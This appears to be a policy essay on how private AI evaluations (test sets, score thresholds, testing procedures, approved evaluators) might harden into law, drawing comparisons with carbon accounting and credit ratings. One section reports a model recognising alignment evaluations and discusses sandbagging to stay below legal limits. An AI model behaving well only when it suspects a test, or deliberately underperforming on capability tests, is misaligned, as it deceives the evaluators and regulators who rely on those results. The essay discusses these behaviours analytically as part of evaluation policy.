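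Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the limit. If 10 per cent marked the point where a model became dangerous, the law would be working as intended when more models crossed it. But if the limit was meant to pick out the few most advanced models, it would soon cover too many. A test also stops being informative once most models get nearly everything right or its questions leak into training data.

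Even a well-chosen limit would need a margin of error. The index has about 240 projects. For a score of 21 per cent, the usual 95 per cent margin is:

1.96 × √(0.21 × 0.79 ÷ 240) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points

A model that scored 21 per cent could easily have scored 18 on a different set of similar projects, so whether it met a legal limit of 20 per cent would depend partly on luck. It would also depend on the model's settings. Anthropic's 41.3 per cent was for Fable 5.2 at high effort, so a law would have to specify which effort setting to test.

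### Models that recognise a test

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on its test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by giving it an opportunity to deceive them.

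The figure doesn't show that suspecting a test made the model behave better. If the model were equally suspicious in ordinary use, its behaviour in the test might still be a good guide to its behaviour there. But if it is suspicious mainly during tests, its good behaviour may not carry over to real work. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but they have to keep improving them as models get better at telling tests from real use.

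In 2015 American authorities exposed software in Volkswagen's diesel cars that detected laboratory tests and reduced pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model may also learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, which makes it harder to know whom to blame.

Score thresholds are especially vulnerable to this. A model could stay below a legal limit, or qualify for the EU code's waiver, by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. The code requires testers to minimise the risk of sandbagging, and it lists a model's ability to tell when it is being evaluated as a possible source of systemic risk. Unlike a fixed set of questions, a rule about procedure can require such precautions and change as testers learn more. Fixed questions also become easier to recognise the longer they stay in use.

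### Who writes, funds and runs the tests

The organisations that write AI tests often have an interest in the scores. Developers write many of the tests they use on their own models. Scale AI, which made DualChem and helped to create the Remote Labor Index, sells data and testing services to AI companies. Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI in 2025. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this at the time. These ties don't prove that any score is wrong, but a legislator who named one of these tests in law would be relying on its funders not to exploit them.

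Public evaluators have a different problem. If Congress made CAISSI the approved evaluator now, outsiders would have little means of checking its work. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the White House recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The White House also finalised in August a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but has not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

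Companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their offices or systems, which gives the evaluators a much better view. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The publication terms differ:

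| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Publication | No company veto | Evaluators publish independently |
| Company's powers | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

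Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison describes METR's access better than its power, because METR depends on an agreement with the company it examines. A bank examiner works for the state and can rely on the law if the bank refuses to cooperate.

In an early report published in November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. That may be true, and METR still published a conclusion that was uncomfortable for Anthropic. But readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust, and they should not have to do that with an approved evaluator's report if a company's legal duties depend on it.

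The EU's independence rules could make it hard for the same evaluators to work for both developers and the regulator. METR now has agreements with two leading developers, and Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors. The Commission would have to weigh such ties before appointing either organisation, although ties do not automatically disqualify an expert. The organisations that know the newest models best may therefore be among the least eligible to test them for the regulator. Stricter rules would protect independence but shrink an already small pool of evaluators, and the code lets a company go ahead without outside evaluators if it has searched properly and found none.

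### Which of the four is likeliest to harden

The testing procedure is the part of an evaluation suite most likely to become law. Article 55 already requires standardised protocols, so a European standards body only has to write a standard that fits, and companies that followed it would be presumed to comply. A procedure also goes out of date more slowly than a set of questions, because testers will still need adequate samples and realistic conditions when today's benchmarks are obsolete. Governments and companies have also found it easier to agree on procedure than on how much risk is acceptable.

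Approved evaluators are a close second, and in the United States they may come first. American legislators have no equivalent of Article 55 to build on, but the largest developers already allow outsiders on their premises, and Amodei's November plan would put evaluators inside AI companies by law. If only a few organisations can carry out a demanding procedure, a law requiring it will in practice favour them, even without naming them.

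Legislators are less likely to write a fixed score into law, except as a trigger for closer examination, because they would have to revise it constantly and defend it against claims that it is arbitrary. Comparisons with an earlier model, as in the EU code, are more durable because the reference model can change without legislators having to write a new number into the law.

A named test set is the least likely to be written into law. A law that cited a fixed version could be useless within a year or two, and one that cited whatever version was current would let a private author change the law. The questions would also have to stay secret for the test to remain useful, but people normally have a right to read the rules that bind them. The European Commission could still add a benchmark to Article 51 of the EU AI Act, most plausibly as one piece of evidence among several. A purchasing agency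 might go further and require a named test, because it can drop the test from its next contract without asking a legislature.

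## How far the carbon comparison holds for AI, and how to limit lock-in

If testing procedures or approved evaluators do become law, whether they would then be as hard to change as the GHG Protocol depends on how closely AI resembles carbon accounting. The argument that AI will go the same way has six steps:

1. Companies wanted a common measure of emissions before governments agreed on one.
2. A private coalition supplied it.
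3. Legislators borrowed it because companies already used it.
4. Borrowing made the measure harder to change.
5. AI evaluation meets the same conditions.
6. AI evaluation is therefore likely to harden into law and then lock in.

### How well the argument describes carbon

Premise 1 is sound, since BP and Holcim both needed a uniform method in the late 1990s. Companies probably wanted a common measure mainly because they expected governments to regulate them, which would mean the demand was never purely private. But they still asked for one years before governments required it.

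Premise 2 needs qualifying, because the US Environmental Protection Agency's support was probably one reason companies followed the Protocol. The standard was still private in the relevant sense, because no legislature or ministry controlled the text.

Premise 3 holds for governments that had no scheme of their own. China, Japan, South Korea and others require companies to use national schemes, although those companies could have used the Protocol. Wide use made the Protocol easy for governments to adopt, but it did not force them to.

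Premise 4 is the weakest of the claims about carbon. Companies, not legislators, are the main opponents of the Protocol's new electricity rules, and its own experts could not agree about forests. The Protocol is also still changing. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) describes the current revision of the Scope 3 rules and a proposal to formally include cloud and AI services in purchased goods and services. The best evidence for the premise comes from the EU, which restored companies' choice of organisational boundary partly to match IFRS S2. The reference to the Protocol's 2004 edition in IFRS S2 therefore helped revive an old rule in the EU. This makes the premise plausible, but it is only one case.

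### Whether AI evaluation meets the same conditions

AI developers need a common measure less than the first carbon reporters did. BP could not run its trading scheme without one, whereas an AI company already has its own tests and can advertise those on which its models do well. No coalition has won general acceptance for a single suite of tests, though some evaluators want to. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that writes AI benchmarks, calls them both "technical tools and diplomatic levers" (quoted in Abdu and Jacobs).

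AI most resembles carbon accounting in that legislators borrow from existing private practice. California and New York took risk frameworks from companies that were already writing them, and the White House accord of September 2026 could lead to more such borrowing. Six companies agreed to adopt internal controls, work with an independent external auditor, and set up board committees to evaluate the auditors' reports. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) quote the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" and report that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. That is accurate for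 now, but carbon reporting was also self-regulation until legislators adopted it.

Four differences between the two fields count against premise 5, though none of them points in only one direction.

People disagree about what makes a model "fair" or "dangerous", so they are less likely to agree on one AI test than on how to count a tonne of CO2. But people can also disagree about how to measure a physical quantity. More than a dozen groups say they are developing standards for the emissions of AI itself, and none of these standards had been widely adopted when *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* appeared.

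A bad measure of a disputed concept is also harder to expose once it is in law. Credit ratings can be checked against outcomes, because investors can see whether borrowers repay or default. Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance have no such check. In 2022 Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six ESG raters and found an average correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Over half of the divergence arose because raters measured the same attributes differently. A test for catastrophic AI risk is even harder to validate than these ratings, because checking it against outcomes would mean waiting for catastrophes to happen.

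Thousands of companies have to adopt any change to carbon accounting, whereas six AI companies can agree on a comparable change quickly, as they more or less did at the White House. The coordination problem behind classic lock-in is therefore unlikely to trap AI developers.

Lock-in could still affect AI developers' customers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 91 per cent of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. If insurers and hospitals wrote a particular grade into their contracts, no single buyer could easily ask for a different one. Because there are so few developers, each also has more influence over the rules than any one company has over the Greenhouse Gas Protocol.

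**Public evaluators.** In 2001 no public body maintained a widely used method for measuring company emissions, whereas governments now test AI models themselves. NIST reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none.

President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, went further. It requires several agencies to "develop and maintain" a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The government therefore controls both the test and the threshold. The scheme is voluntary, and Fortune (2026) quotes the order's assurance that it creates no licensing requirement. Still, Skadden's *New AI Executive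 Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider preparing for the test and to check whether their release schedules should allow up to 30 days for government access.

The basic design of the Corporate Standard has lasted 25 years, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. A test that becomes outdated so quickly has little time to build up the users, software and auditors that made the Protocol easy for legislators to adopt. But if legislators did adopt such a test, it would become harmful much sooner than the Protocol.

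Premise 5 is therefore false for individual tests but mostly true for risk frameworks, outside audits and the terms people use to discuss AI risk. These change slowly enough for people to adopt them, and legislators have already started to borrow them.

### Published comparisons with audits and ratings

Most writers who compare AI evaluation with another private measure choose finance. *Auditing of AI* (2024) traces modern financial auditing to a British act of 1844 that required directors to issue audited accounts to investors. It also cites the accounting scholar Michael Power, who criticized auditing as a "ritual of verification". Applied to AI, his criticism is that an audit could reassure the public while revealing little about the model.

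*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is more hopeful. It treats system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, as the equivalent of financial statements, and safety and security measures as the equivalent of internal controls. Auditors would check whether the public claims are credible and whether the controls work. But it also warns, citing the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, that reliance on a few large clients, and pressure to keep them, can distort auditors' incentives. This problem would probably be worse in AI, because an evaluator of the most advanced models has only a handful of possible clients.

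Kalkar and colleagues compare AI evaluators with the agencies that rated mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies, and a bank that did not get a top rating from one could go to another. To prevent this in AI, they propose that companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund and that an independent administrator choose the evaluator. In the United States, compulsory fees already fund the oversight of company auditors, and drug makers pay for the government's review of their products. The proposal would remove the evaluator's reason to please the client, but the administrator would become very powerful and would need protection from capture.

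Evidence from ESG ratings supports the same concern about money. *Toward Trustworthy Evaluation of Sustainability Rating Methodologies* (2026) cites research finding that commercial ties can raise the scores of companies that are clients of a rater's parent firm. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) looks to clinical trials and aviation, where compulsory disclosure, independent audits and incident reports provide information that private incentives do not.

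These comparisons mainly concern who pays the evaluator and who checks the result. They are less useful for judging whether a government can remove a private measure after writing it into law, as American regulators had to do with credit ratings.

### Removing credit ratings from federal rules

John Moody began rating railroad bonds for investors in 1909. In the 1970s the rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging the issuers of the securities, according to *Statement on the Removal of References to Credit Ratings from Regulation M*, by a commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Federal regulators had meanwhile begun to use the ratings in their own rules. Some of these rules required investors or firms to use the ratings, as another commissioner, Lizarraga (2023), points out.

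Before 2008, credit ratings understated the risk of complex securities, and sudden downgrades then added to the financial panic. In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which ordered the SEC to remove every reference to credit ratings from its regulations and substitute other standards of creditworthiness.

The SEC removed references to credit ratings from its rules for brokers and investment funds in December 2013, about three and a half years after the act. The last references were in Regulation M, which stops people involved in selling new securities from manipulating their price. Regulation M exempted securities with a good rating, and the SEC removed that exemption only in June 2023, almost 13 years after the act. Davis Polk's *SEC removes references to credit ratings from Regulation M* counts this as the SEC's third attempt in 15 years. The vote was unanimous, which suggests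 that finding a substitute for ratings was harder than agreeing to remove them.

There were two substitutes. For ordinary bonds, as freewritings.law (2023) explains, the issuer must have a probability of default of 0.055 per cent or less over a set period, or about 1 in 1,800. The bank that leads the sale calculates this figure with a structural credit risk model, a formula that typically compares the value of a company's assets with its debts. The rule therefore no longer relies on rating agencies, but a private firm with an interest in the sale still measures the risk. For securities backed by pools of loans, the exemption now depends on whether the issuer has registered the sale on a particular SEC form, whose conditions the SEC itself controls.

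Ratings stayed in wide use after regulators removed them from these rules. Issuers still pay the agencies, and the three largest agencies still account for over 90 per cent of outstanding ratings. When the Federal Reserve began buying company bonds during the pandemic in 2020, it used ratings to decide which ones qualified. Dodd-Frank's duty to remove ratings applied only to federal agencies, so state insurance regulators could go on using them.

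The 13 years somewhat overstate the difficulty, because Regulation M is a narrow rule and the SEC dealt with some more important references much sooner. But even the faster removals followed a financial crisis and an explicit order from Congress, and a regulator that merely suspected an AI test was out of date would have neither.

This evidence changes the prediction we should draw from premise 6. Some private measures of AI risk have already entered law, and more are likely to. Strict lock-in is unlikely because there are so few developers. The more realistic danger is that an outdated measure stays in law because nobody has a substitute ready and no legislature makes removing it a priority.

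### Four things an AI law could freeze

If a law fixes a particular test, developers will keep training for it after it has stopped separating safe models from unsafe ones. Dave and colleagues simulated this kind of distortion in a market with six AI companies, a regulator and 51 groups of customers. They measured the gap between each model's benchmark scores and how well it met customers' needs. Keeping the questions and their weights private narrowed the gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, because the hidden weights rewarded a different mix of skills. The researchers treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses, since their own definition of customer satisfaction partly determines the result. But it gives reason to doubt that secret questions alone would keep a legal test accurate.

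The closest parallel in carbon accounting to an outdated AI test is minor. IFRS S2 lets part of a company keep using old global warming potentials where another law requires it. This changes the figure for landfill methane by about 4 per cent, whereas an AI test of the same age could be worthless.

A law can also fix the boundary of an evaluation, meaning which models and harms evaluators examine. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have annual outside audits of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would require similar assessments nationwide every six months. Kalkar and colleagues warn that such laws could entrench an "evaluation gap", because evaluators would become good at answering developers' questions and have little to offer the organisations that use AI. In their example, one model both drafts emails and screens job applicants, and only the screening may need an independent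 evaluation.

Legislators have a good reason to start with catastrophes, because nobody can undo them. Starting there becomes harmful if they cannot extend the boundary later. The closest parallel is Scope 3 in California, where an old accounting boundary now limits what the state can require.

Several states are creating lists of evaluators. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets organisations apply to the state for designation as independent verifiers, although developers don't have to hire one. Connecticut can choose up to five verifiers for a pilot programme, and companies that pass may use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. These laws do not name a permanent evaluator, but there are few evaluators to choose from. Kalkar and colleagues cite research finding that evaluators and developers' staff often share social circles and ideas about risk. If the few approved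 evaluators all overlook the same danger, it may be present in every model they approve.

The withdrawn American rule for federal suppliers would have created this risk for carbon, since large contractors would have needed approval from one private body, the Science Based Targets initiative. Regulators can reduce the risk by rotating evaluators, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that each new evaluator has to learn a developer's systems from the beginning. Rotation also does little good if the next evaluator has the same training and assumptions as the last.

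A shared vocabulary can outlast the tests and evaluators that use it. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI governance, proposes a minimum set of common metrics, including energy use and the origin of training data, so that regulators can compare reports while each keeps its own legal limits. This is sensible, but harms without a metric would tend to go unreported.

Carbon accounting's vocabulary of three scopes survived in Australia, where parliament rejected much of the Protocol's method, and in places where officials later cut the number of companies that must report. AI may already have an equivalent in California's definition of catastrophic risk, whose thresholds reappear in New York's law and in Anthropic's draft federal bill. An AI failure that seriously injured 40 people would fall below those thresholds unless it also caused enough property damage. Locking in a vocabulary does less immediate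 harm than locking in a test, but it is probably harder to reverse, because changing the vocabulary breaks the comparison with earlier years.

### Drafting choices and their costs

Legislators can use six main methods to give a private test legal force without making it permanent:

| Drafting choice | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dated reference with scheduled reviews | Everyone knows which version applies | The test can become useless between reviews |
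| Undated reference | The test stays current without new legislation | A private author can change the law |
| Stated goal, with a presumption of compliance for approved tests | Developers may use a better method | The regulator needs experts who can judge it |
| Public ownership of the test | Officials control its content and timing | It depends on public budgets and political priorities |
| Several accepted suites | No single author controls the measure | Developers can choose the easiest |
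| Expiry date | Someone has to decide whether to keep it | Protection can lapse by accident |

The danger of offering several suites is easy to underestimate. Suppose a model that deserves to fail has a 20 per cent chance of passing any one suite. If its developer can try five, and the results are independent, the chance that it passes at least one is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67, or 67 per cent

Real suites overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but letting the developer choose the suite always favours the developer. Requiring a pass on all five causes the opposite problem of rejecting safe models. A safe model with a 95 per cent chance of passing each suite would fail at least one about 23 per cent of the time. A regulator could avoid both problems by choosing the suite itself after the developer has submitted the model.

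Public ownership solves the problem of private control but can weaken accountability. For example, the American test of hacking ability is classified, which keeps developers from training on the questions and criminals from learning which attacks officials fear. But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the test works, or whether officials set the threshold to suit a particular company.

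Expiry dates have a mixed record. The 1994 US ban on many semi-automatic weapons had a ten-year limit and lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. An AI law could reduce this risk by letting only the reference to the test expire, while the underlying duty continues.

The third choice in the table is the best basis for a statute, provided it includes an expiry date like the one in the last choice. The legislature would state the goal, for example that a developer must show its model does not give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. An agency would then publish a list of dated tests, and a developer that passed one would be presumed to comply. Each test would leave the list after, say, 18 months unless the agency renewed it. If the agency failed to act, the developer would still have to meet the goal, but would need to defend its own choice of test.

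This would need a well-staffed agency, and a weak one might renew every test automatically. Companies would also find it less predictable than a fixed pass mark. Some risks have no good test yet. Kalkar and colleagues suggest separating what evaluators can already measure reliably from what they cannot, and adding duties as methods improve. Evaluators would have to admit when they had no reliable method for a question, which is better than listing a poor test because the law requires one.

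A similar rule could apply to evaluators. A bill in Ohio would let the state revoke an evaluator's licence if its methods became obsolete. This idea is useful, but someone would have to decide when a method is obsolete, and the evaluator would have a strong incentive to contest that decision.

### How soon the first review should come

Under SB 253, California must review its reporting deadlines and its qualifications for outside checkers in 2029, but it cannot start the optional review of the accounting standard itself until 2033, ten years after the act. If the Air Resources Board then chose a replacement, it would have to write new regulations. The first regulations took effect three years after the act, so if the new ones took as long, companies would start using the replacement in about 2036.

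A ten-year review cycle is slow but tolerable for a measure as stable as the Corporate Standard, but it would be far too slow for AI. A legislature that wrote an AI test into law in December 2016 would be due for its first review now. It might well have chosen ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs that was last held in 2017. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, that same year, so the law would have required the wrong test for almost the whole ten years.

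Paskov and colleagues argue that rigid evaluation standards could do harm if nobody has a way to update them. Their suggestion of an update about every 12 months is a reasonable maximum interval, but a law could also require an early review when there is evidence that a test has stopped working, for example because most leading models pass it, its questions have leaked, or models regularly recognise it. Developers might exploit such a trigger, for instance by leaking the questions of a test they dislike. The trigger should therefore start a review without suspending the test, and the agency should keep a replacement ready, which the SEC lacked for most of those 13 years.
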